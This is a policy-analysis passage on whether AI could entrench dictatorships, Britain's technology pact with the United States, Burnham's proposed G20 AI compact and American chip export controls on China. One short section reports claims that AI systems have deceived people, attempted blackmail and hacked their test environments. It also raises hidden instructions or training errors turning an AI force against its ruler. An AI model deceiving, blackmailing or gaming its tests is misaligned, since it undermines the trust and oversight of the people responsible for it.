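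A ruler would prefer to find opponents before they protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can solve the problem of false alarms, but the size of that problem depends on the error rate. The 10,000 false alarms in their example would fall to about one if the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million instead of one in a hundred. Their other two objections are harder to answer. People change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and officials misuse it or distort its data. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Amodei's forecast that AI could list everybody who privately disagrees with a government depends on a way around both problems, and nobody has built a system that can make such a list.

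Amodei also described how AI could help people who oppose dictatorships. Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people. An AI that was better at this than Popović and available on everyone's phone might help dissidents around the world. But it could only help where the government couldn't block it, and China already blocks ChatGPT.

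**Economic failure.** Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could raise growth to tens of percent a year, which would let a ruler buy a good deal of support. The ruler might also need less support, because a government funded by data centres and robots does not need its people's labour or taxes, and a general strike would do it much less harm. Some oil-rich monarchies, which live mainly off exports, are roughly comparable, and several have proved very durable. But a state with one main source of income is vulnerable to anyone who can cut it off, and a dictatorship that ran on imported chips would have that problem until it could make its own.

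**Defeat from outside.** Foreign armies ended the rule of Hitler, Idi Amin and Pol Pot. AGI could protect a dictator from invasion, but nuclear weapons already provide much of that protection. North Korea is poor and has no significant AI industry, yet the Kim family has ruled it since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. Its survival is evidence that extreme entrenchment is possible, but it also weakens the claim that AI would be the deciding factor.

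Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had put the chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years, and then lasting at least another thousand, at 5%. He admitted that the number involved guesswork, and the record of past regimes couldn't provide a much better one. The history of how dictatorships end is solid evidence about what AGI would have to overcome, but judging whether it would succeed requires reasoning about machines that don't exist yet.

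### Control of the machines

All of these scenarios require AI that reliably does what the ruler wants. Amodei's own essay gives reasons to doubt that AI will be this reliable. He reports that AI systems have deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated by hacking their test environments, and he describes training them as more an art than a science. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole plan largely on these grounds. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests.

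For a short crackdown, a dictator may not need perfect machines, only ones more dependable than soldiers. But soldiers decide individually whether to obey, while thousands of copies of one model share the same faults, so an engineer's hidden instruction or an error in training could turn the entire force against him at once. This danger returns with each new model, and a regime that hopes to last for centuries would have to replace its models many times without a serious mistake.

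### How long a lead would last

A dictator would need a lead over other countries to conquer the world, though not to entrench himself at home. Aschenbrenner's figures suggest roughly how large that lead would have to be. If AI fitted a century of progress into a decade, making research about ten times as fast, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress. That is roughly the gap Aschenbrenner sees between the coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would be worth less than two years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might still be decisive, because in that time the leader's AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it and shut down enemy forces by hacking. That would require progress much faster than a tenfold speed-up, and the evidence so far doesn't settle whether it will happen.

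The Gulf War is also an odd model for permanent rule. The coalition stopped after 100 hours of ground fighting and left Saddam Hussein in power. Iraqis rose against him in March 1991, but his remaining troops crushed the uprisings, and he ruled for another 12 years.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to conquest. Aschenbrenner suggests that tiny drones and better sensors could find and disable a rival's arsenal, and Amodei adds the possibility of cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. Amodei says only that he is "not totally sure" deterrence would hold. The attack would have to be nearly perfect, because a single surviving missile can destroy a city. Suppose a country had 100 launchers in separate hiding places, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 would be 37%.

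Aschenbrenner also makes the best case that leads in AI are short. In 2024 he wrote that China could trivially infiltrate American AI companies, that someone could pass on the key algorithms in a one-hour call, and that the vital secrets might leak within one or two years. A thief who took a finished model wouldn't need to train one. By then the Chinese model Yi-Large had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4, a little over a year after GPT-4's release. But if secrets leak this easily, a dictatorship that got ahead would also struggle to keep its lead. Copying therefore makes a world dictatorship less likely, but it also makes it harder to keep powerful AI away from existing dictatorships.

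Aschenbrenner replies that the companies must tighten their security at once. Anthropic replies that stolen software still needs chips to run on. Amodei also argues that AI now helps to build its own successors, so the leader may pull further ahead with every generation. He reports that AI writes much of Anthropic's code and already speeds up the company's work considerably, which is some evidence that this loop has started. But a follower can also use AI for research and can skip the leader's failed experiments, and nobody has shown which of them gains more.

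### If a democracy wins

A lead large enough to stop a dictator from taking over the world would also let whoever holds it take over. Aschenbrenner accepts this, writing that anyone with superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and he puts his hope in the American constitution. Amodei worries most about China's Communist Party and second most about democracies with advanced AI, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass the people who would normally refuse an illegal order. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, give branches of government other than the executive a say over autonomous weapons, and treat some of the worst uses of AI as crimes against humanity.

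These limits might protect citizens of the winning countries, but they would not reassure a rival. Amodei also sets out a stronger position, that autocracy becomes unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who read this alongside a plan for overwhelming military superiority would have good reason to distrust any promise of non-interference. Aschenbrenner expects each side to feel strong pressure to disable its rival's data centres before the rival's lead becomes irreversible.

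Caplan's objection is broader, because he thought the great political danger was movement towards world government. He warned on Econlib that exaggerated fears of disaster could be used to justify one, and that unification might be a greater threat than the disaster it was supposed to prevent. The entente would not be a world government, and its members could vote out their leaders, unlike people under the regimes that worried him. But it would aim for a world in which no outside power could challenge it. If its leading members later stopped being democracies, they would no longer face the strong foreign rivals that, in Caplan's account, make a totalitarian state hard to sustain.

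## Britain's technology pact with the United States

Amodei's coalition of democracies is only a proposal, but Britain and the United States have tried something like it on a small scale. On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The British ambassador in Washington had argued for it as a way to keep China from winning a technology race. The American government suspended it three months later in a trade dispute. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the two countries had only partly revived it by late October 2026.

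### The ambassador's argument

Peter Mandelson, a former Labour cabinet minister, became Britain's ambassador to the United States in February 2025 and soon began to press for a technology partnership. His opinion article in The Hill that spring, *Tech partnership can make US, UK economies great again*, begins with the Manhattan Project, in which British scientists helped the United States build the atomic bomb. Mandelson described the two countries' research as arguably "our greatest defense of the values and freedoms we cherish". He also wanted a technology partnership to be central to any trade deal, and the American government later used this link between technology and trade against Britain.

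On 27 May Mandelson spoke more directly about China. In *Renewing the Transatlantic Alliance*, he told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that he feared nothing in the world more than China "winning the race for technological dominance". He considered China a far more formidable rival than the Soviet Union had been. He said Britain and the United States were the only Western countries with trillion-dollar technology sectors and research to match, so they should work together, with AI as "the spearpoint of that collaboration". He also wanted both governments to stop stifling new technology with excessive regulation and to release its potential "for human benefit and Western advantage".

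This argument starts at step 4 of the six. Mandelson assumed that a Chinese lead would be dangerous and moved straight to joint action (step 5) and lighter rules (step 6). The published lecture does not explain how AI would help the Communist Party, or any other government, stay in power. He came closest at the same event, where The Japan Times reported him saying that China would be able to do things that "cascade down" to every other country. That resembles step 3, but he could have meant surveillance systems, technical standards or cheap electric cars. Much of the lecture would apply just as well to a democratic rival. American politicians expressed similar worries about Japan's lead in memory chips in the 1980s.

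The Ditchley Foundation (2025), a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, invited Mandelson to give its annual lecture on 6 September. *Mandelson pushes UK-US tech pact*, an article on the small local site West Midlands News, reports that he wanted the coming pact to rank alongside the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, under which the two countries share nuclear weapons technology. He reportedly added biotechnology to the fields in which China might overtake the West, and said that only Washington had the resources and determination to compete. As reported, this argument too was about which country leads and did not address how a government might use the technology on its own people. In May he had wanted Britain to become less dependent on America while staying "inseparably linked" to it. By September, according to The Independent, he called the partnership "indispensable to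 the functioning of our nation".

The history of the 1958 agreement doesn't entirely support him. In 1946 Congress barred American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with foreigners, including the British scientists who had helped build the first bombs. Britain then built its own, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States agreed to share again in 1958, partly because the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed it and partly because Britain now had something to offer. A government following this example might build up its own technology before signing an agreement.

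Mandelson presented Brexit as a regulatory advantage. He told reporters in July that Britain could regulate technology in a "friendly way" because European Union rules no longer bound it, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025). He added that the government was very conscious of online harms and the protection of children, an issue that later became one of the main points of dispute.

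Other British ministers also used the Cold War as a guide. Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, argued that American entrepreneurs had outpaced Soviet central control and that Britain "must think like the US, not act like the USSR". That comparison assumes China will fail as the Soviet Union did, but China's record of innovation suggests otherwise. Kyle, who was business secretary by the time the pact ran into trouble, also warned that without its own AI industry Britain would "always be beholden to others". The pact would bring more American technology into Britain, so his two points are in tension.

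Prime Minister Keir Starmer dismissed Mandelson on 11 September, a week before the signing, over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In a farewell email that day, Mandelson apparently called the partnership "my personal pride and joy". The campaign group Foxglove published the quotation in *UK Government must disclose Mandelson's role in UK-US tech deal* (2026), which also complains of a possible conflict of interest. As late as February 2026, Mandelson still held a stake in Global Counsel, the lobbying firm he had founded, which in 2024 had listed OpenAI and the data company Palantir as clients. Foxglove wants the government to disclose his part in the negotiations, but it has not shown that the stake changed any clause of the agreement.

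### What the two governments signed

The pact's full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and that of the United Kingdom, lists what the two governments "intend" to do together.

| Subject | What the governments intend |
|---|---|
| AI policy | Advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and the use of American and British AI |
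| AI exports | Promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" |
| AI research | Run joint programmes and share computing time and data, with a focus on medicine, biotechnology, fusion and space |
| AI testing | Have the two countries' AI institutes work on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff |
| Nuclear energy | Complete reactor design reviews within two years and site licensing within one, and stop using Russian fuel by the end of 2028 |
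| Quantum technology | Be the first to reach "true quantum advantage", and set up a taskforce to compare machines |
| Research security | Share ways of spotting threats to universities and companies, and lead allies to adopt similar practices |

Unlike the 1958 agreement, which is a treaty, the memorandum isn't legally binding, and it commits neither government to spending money. Either can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they can't agree on a date. The governments also tied the start of the memorandum to "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a non-binding trade framework they had signed in May 2025.

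The memorandum does not mention China, democracy, surveillance or authoritarian rule. Its nearest phrases are "freedom and prosperity" and "shared values". It mentions Russia once, as a supplier of nuclear fuel, and "strategic competitors" once, also in the nuclear section, where the governments hope to beat them "to market dominance". Diplomats often avoid naming a rival, and Mandelson's speeches leave little doubt that he had China in mind. But the memorandum also adds no restriction on selling chips to China and no rule against selling surveillance technology to dictators. A joint campaign to export the full stack could supply an autocracy as easily as a democracy, subject only to each country's existing export laws. Polyakova and Meserole had asked for the opposite, tighter export controls, in 2019.

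The two governments also described the pact differently. In the text, both countries export AI. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack" and spreading pro-innovation policies worldwide, which makes Britain sound more like a customer. According to the announcement, the pact also commits Britain to give up Russian nuclear fuel, although the memorandum creates no obligations.

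The effect of the "pro-innovation" clause depends on what Britain would have done without it. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the clause could shape British law in the coming years. But the previous Conservative government had already used "pro-innovation" in the title of its 2023 policy paper on AI regulation, and Britain had no general AI law to repeal. The clause gave ministers another reason not to pass one, though it would be hard to prove that it stopped them.

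The testing clause is the one most clearly about safety, and Britain contributes at least as much to testing as it receives. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

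### How a trade dispute stopped the pact

In December 2025 Kratsios announced that the pact would resume only when Britain had made "substantial progress" on trade. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* cites a Financial Times report that American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. IT Pro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* also lists complaints about Britain's tax on large technology companies and the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from harmful content.

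None of these grievances concerned China. If the American government had believed that its lead in AI depended on British help, it would hardly have given up that help to sell more food. It may have thought that Britain had little to add, or that suspending the memorandum would do no harm because intelligence and military cooperation would continue. Either explanation weakens the claim that allies must move together to keep the lead. At the very least, the administration did not treat the pact as urgent.

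Talks resumed in February 2026 on civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to Reuters' *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The article did not list AI, which Mandelson had wanted to put first, among the subjects. In May, the business group BritishAmerican Business reviewed the wider trade framework. Its *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal One-Year Progress Review* (Lentini and Adam, 2026) reported that most of the technology work had been on hold for months, with a limited restart only in nuclear energy. Trade in some goods had gone better. For example, each country had given the other a tariff-free quota of 13,000 tonnes of beef, and Britain had kept its food safety standards.

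The tax has been the hardest issue to settle. Since 2020 Britain has charged 2% on the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from Britain, so it falls mainly on large companies, many of them American. It raised £678 million in 2023–24 and more than £800 million the next year, according to LBC's *Trump threatens UK and other countries with 100% tariffs over digital taxes*.

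In April 2026 Trump threatened "a big tariff" if Britain kept the tax. Quinn, in *They're trying to make a quick buck*, links the threat to a wider quarrel, since Starmer had just refused to join the war against Iran. In June Trump raised the threatened tariff to 100% on all goods from any country with such a tax, and said it would override existing trade deals. Britain sells the United States roughly £60 billion of goods a year, so about £75 of exports would face the tariff for every £1 the tax brings in.

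Trump might find the threat difficult to carry out. The US Supreme Court ruled in February that the emergency powers law behind his broadest tariffs does not authorise tariffs, and the main alternatives either cap the rate or require an investigation first. Even so, Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, soon signalled that he might reconsider the tax. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, reported the change in August, after the Trump administration had warned that the threat was "not a bluff". Kirkwood, citing Politico, describes a narrower offer, in which Britain would replace the tax with "a global solution" once one was in place.

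In September a group of British civil society organisations urged Burnham to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies. Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax say civil society* (2026) contains their letter. By then the United States, Britain's main ally, was also demanding that the government cut the tax, and the government had neither cut nor extended it.

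Kirkwood thinks online safety may be even harder to settle than the tax. Negotiators can compromise on the amount of a tax, but British ministers see the Online Safety Act as protection for children, while some American officials call such rules censorship. Step 5 assumes that democracies share enough values to write common rules for technology, but Britain and the United States disagree about which policy on online speech is the liberal one.

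Lentini and Adam conclude that talks under the trade framework have helped Britain keep a better position than many other countries, but have not consistently restrained the United States where it sees a core interest. This judgement comes from a business group and is favourable to the deal, and it also describes the technology pact fairly well.

### The investment and who controls it

Around the state visit, American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the data-centre company CoreWeave pledged a combined £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure. techUK's *Global tech and trade policy update* also lists smaller sums, such as £500 million from the investment company BlackRock for data centres and £39 million from Scale AI for its London headquarters. Not all of this was new money. Oracle, for example, "reaffirmed" an earlier $5 billion commitment.

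Companies made the pledges, and the memorandum did nothing to enforce them. Kirkwood reports that companies have since abandoned some of them, citing an April 2026 Guardian article on OpenAI's withdrawal. Many British people also oppose the data centres, which puts the remaining plans at risk whatever the US government does.

If all of the data centres were built, Britain would gain some control over AI, but less than their location suggests. The buildings would be subject to British planning law and courts, and would rely on British electricity suppliers. But American export law would govern the supply of new Nvidia chips, and the company running the service would answer to American courts as well as British ones and could withdraw a model or change its terms. In an emergency, ministers could seize the buildings and machines, but they would soon need software updates and replacement chips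 that they could not seize.

*A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, gives an example of this kind of dependence. Elon Musk boasted that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he disconnected its army from Starlink, his satellite internet service. RUSI warns that the political ties of American technology executives could expose British infrastructure to similar uncertainty, and asks how their investments might affect British debates on tax and online harms. An interviewee named Masood puts the complaint more briefly in IT Pro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership*: "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard."

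The computing capacity is still worth having, because researchers and hospitals need it whoever owns it. A country that refused American data centres would probably rent the same service from American data centres abroad, with less legal control and fewer jobs. Britain also depended on American technology long before the pact, and Google bought DeepMind, London's best-known AI company, in 2014. Users who want a model that no American company can withdraw can download an open-weight one, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and carry some of the censorship that Pan and Xu and others have measured.

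The government has begun to pay for alternatives to American suppliers. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two contracts from a £180 million programme on 2 December 2026. One went to Arondite, which will help the armed forces run AI on the front line, and the other to Doubleword, which works on cheaper computing for government. The companies keep the intellectual property. The whole programme is worth less than 0.6% of the American pledges, so it might give Britain a few useful specialities, but it won't replace the American suppliers.

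### Access to models and military cooperation

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so friendship with the United States might get Britain early access to their models, though events in 2026 only weakly support this. In April the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Other countries then wanted to learn from the institute, according to Technology Secretary Liz Kendall in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But most of the pact was on hold at the time, so the institute evidently didn't need the memorandum to test the model. It had built up its own expertise since 2023.

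By September the access looked less secure. Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to a Financial Times report described in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. When the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked about this in Parliament, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also provide solutions. The memorandum would not have helped him even if it had been in full operation, because it covers cooperation between the two governments' institutes and places no duty on companies. A British law could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but companies could refuse to sell there, so the law's strength would depend on how much the British market was worth.

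Military cooperation has gone more smoothly. On 22 September 2026 Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems, as The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reported. The partnership links the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office with Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. Starmer launched the taskforce in June to get AI to the armed forces faster and exempted it from some of the usual financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Its first tasks include processing intelligence data and helping to plan operations.

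Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes the partnership's aim as "trusted and interoperable capabilities" for areas such as sea lanes and airspace. Interoperable systems can exchange data and work together, which matters greatly to forces that expect to fight side by side. Interoperability also usually means that the smaller partner adopts the larger one's formats and software. Burnham spoke of deterring "those who threaten our security" without naming a country.

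The two governments agreed on this partnership while their talks on tax and online safety were stuck. Their military relationship seems to have survived the trade dispute, as it survived Starmer's refusal to fight in Iran. This is good evidence that the countries' security ties are durable, and a reason to doubt that Britain must give way on tax or online safety to preserve them.

### Alignment or independence

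The case for aligning with the United States is mostly about size. Britain can't fund frontier AI on an American scale. If the choice is between American and Chinese suppliers, the American ones are subject to independent courts and a free press, and Britain has shared intelligence with the United States for decades. American voters can also remove a government that does things Britain dislikes. People who expect the strong version of step 4, in which the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, would consider it reckless for Britain to stand apart from the democracy most likely to build it first.

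William Matthews of Chatham House argued for a different policy before the pact existed, in *The world should take the prospect of Chinese tech dominance seriously* (2025). He took the Chinese challenge as seriously as Mandelson did, and expected at least a long competition between China and the United States, with China overtaking everyone else. But he thought the interests of America's allies would increasingly diverge from America's, and advised them to align with neither technology superpower. He said they should pool their research and manufacturing, and pursue "strategic indispensability", a Japanese idea in which a country becomes the best source of something others need.

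Matthews's prediction about diverging interests has held up well. Within a year the United States suspended the pact over food rules and a tax, and within 18 months it threatened Britain with a 100% tariff. His remedy is less proven. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain have strong companies in several fields, but they also compete with one another, and no such group has built an AI industry to match America's. Techno-democracies were also supposed to gain from pooling their strengths under Cohen and Fontaine's plan, but that plan included the United States.

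A later Chatham House analysis forecasts that China will reach general technological parity with the United States and calls adapting to this a priority for Britain. If that forecast is right, a pact meant to keep the West ahead probably can't achieve its goal. Britain would then need to limit its dependence on both countries and might also need Chinese cooperation on some of the risks.

Critics also fear that the pact will weaken British rules. Kirkwood asks whether the government will trade away its power to regulate digital companies for closer ties with Washington. A related objection, published in Just Security, is that British leaders have delayed regulation and sought investment before working out what AI can do for the British people. Britain had not repealed the digital tax or the Online Safety Act by late October 2026, though Kirkwood reports that Starmer's government almost cut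 the tax in return for lower tariffs. Some of the pressure for lighter regulation came from within Britain. Starmer had wanted to "mainline" AI into the nation's veins, and his critics accused his government of undermining its own regulators to look friendly to business. The government might therefore have kept its rules light without any request from Washington.

Burnham suggested before taking office that he would drop the "tech boosterism" and enforce rules more strictly. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in his first week, expected his challenge to be balancing domestic priorities against a harsher geopolitical environment. In practice he has tried to avoid choosing, moving closer to Brussels alongside the defence partnership with Washington. In June, under Starmer, Kyle had proposed a technology partnership with the European Union similar to the American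 one (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). In November British and European companies welcomed plans for a digital partnership covering AI and cybersecurity (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*).

The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), from the summit of 20 November, lists democracy, the rule of law and human rights as common values in its first paragraph. The American memorandum mentions none of them. Such phrases are easy to include, and European leaders put them in most of their statements, so they are weak evidence of what the two sides will do. Still, someone who read only these two documents would think the European one was the alliance of democracies and the American one was a commercial agreement.

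### Burnham's G20 compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham told the United Nations in September that he would put AI at the heart of the presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute had written to him that AI which builds better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute also saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

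Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in the city in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

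In Burnham's account, the greatest danger is that people lose control of AI, whoever builds it. Mandelson feared a Chinese victory, which a faster Western programme might prevent. A faster programme would not prevent a loss of control, which could happen in an American laboratory as easily as in a Chinese one. Burnham's plan therefore needs China's agreement, whereas the technology pact was meant to beat China.

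It also needs the agreement of the United States, which looks unlikely. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That month his administration persuaded every G20 member, including Britain, to endorse the "Carolina Principles", a set of non-binding guidelines for new technology. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles call for separate rules in each sector, advise against new regulatory bodies for AI, and ask governments to consider the downsides of delaying new products. An existing body such as the AI Security Institute could carry out independent checks, so they need not require a new regulator. But Britain supports both documents even though they generally favour opposite approaches.

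China and Russia also endorsed the Carolina Principles, which take a light-touch approach to AI regulation, at an American meeting. In the argument for a technology race, however, light regulation is a way for democracies to defeat autocracies. China and Russia may have signed up only because the text isn't binding. Even so, a government's attitude to AI regulation is evidently a poor guide to whether it is democratic.

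Supporters of a race reasonably object that, under Burnham's plan, China might sign and then cheat. Independent checks would be the obvious protection, but the four guardrails do not specify who would inspect a Chinese or American developer. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for standards before this month's G20 summit in Florida, where Trump will hand over the group's presidency.

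The preparations have been hurried. The Greek news site enikos.gr, relaying a Politico investigation of 4 December, reports that Burnham and his staff were still working on the principles over the weekend before he presented them. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal of work. A Labour MP called the approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. Some officials have a more modest plan, which would start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves and leave any formal agreement for later.

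If the two largest powers refuse, Britain could try what one senior figure called something close to a "coalition of the willing". In April, Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security. Such a group would include few of the frontier companies but many of their customers, and it could make testing a condition of selling to them. Doing so would expose its members to the same tariff threats that Britain has faced over a 2% tax.

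Meanwhile, the compact has become a reason to delay AI legislation in Britain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek agreement abroad before introducing a domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Diplomats expect the outline of any deal by about March 2027, with the leaders deciding in November. But Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

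## The race with China as an argument in Washington

The American government suspended its pact with Britain over food rules and a tax, but at home officials and companies cite the race with China to support almost any technology policy. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," says Samm Sacks of the think tank New America in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Since 2022 American administrations have cited the race as their reason both for keeping advanced AI chips from China and for selling them to it.

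### Keeping chips from China

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It officially cited military uses and human rights abuses. According to Transformer, some officials also believed that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. This belief was only part of the motive at the time, a month before ChatGPT came out, but it became more influential in the administration afterwards.

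The policy follows from the strong version of step 4. If one breakthrough decides the contest, the United States should withhold whatever brings China closer to that breakthrough, even if American companies lose sales. Amodei's entente strategy relies on the same controls.

Supporters can point to a gap in computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1–2% of the American figure of 6.89 million. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also said publicly that a lack of advanced chips holds them back.

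Critics reply that the controls didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing R1 in January 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) presents this as a catch-22: either the controls worked and DeepSeek managed without American chips, or they failed and DeepSeek got the chips anyway. A third possibility is that DeepSeek used American chips that the controls allowed. DeepSeek said it trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell in China until late 2023. In that case, the first rules were too loose, but that doesn't show that tighter ones would fail.

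*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made Chinese AI development more expensive and less certain, and links them to China's work on models that need less computing power. The controls have probably slowed China, but nobody has a good estimate of how many months of delay they have caused.

### Selling chips to China

Trump's officials continued to describe AI development as a race but changed the definition of winning. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is all the chips, software and models that an AI service needs. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called predictions of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong".

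If AGI is far away, countries gain influence mainly through sales and standards (the mild version of step 4), so every customer matters, including Chinese ones. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own chips. Nvidia, which makes the American chips, agreed and called export controls "misguided".

In the summer of 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded Trump to let the company resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's rules. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called this "a strategic misstep". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World recounts that Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy the H20, and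 within weeks China's internet regulator had banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. American companies can hardly make China dependent on their chips if the Chinese government can ban their purchase.

In December 2025 Trump went further and cleared sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, with a 25% fee going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the resulting licensing data. Mast is a Republican, so this was not a dispute between the parties.

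Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military. Even if four H200s are worth only one B300, the approved chips would have exceeded the highest estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026.

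Far fewer chips reached China. By May about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* that it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Neither side's prediction about the effects of large sales has therefore been tested.

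The policy of selling chips to China is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI will entrench the Communist Party. Police can run facial recognition as well on American chips as on Chinese ones, and Nvidia has worked with Chinese surveillance companies before. Dependence on American suppliers would restrain the police only if Washington were willing to cut off the chips over how they were used, and the 25% fee on sales gives it a reason to keep supplying them.

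People can also accept the mild version of step 4 and still oppose the sales. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that the winner will be whoever best turns AI into broad economic and social gains, but he still recommended export controls (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*).

### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy chips could still rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means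 more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of computing power.

That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The limit is fairly strict, since DeepSeek trained R1's underlying model on nearly three times as many chips, though these were H800s, which are weaker. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

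The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, unless the buyer is approved.

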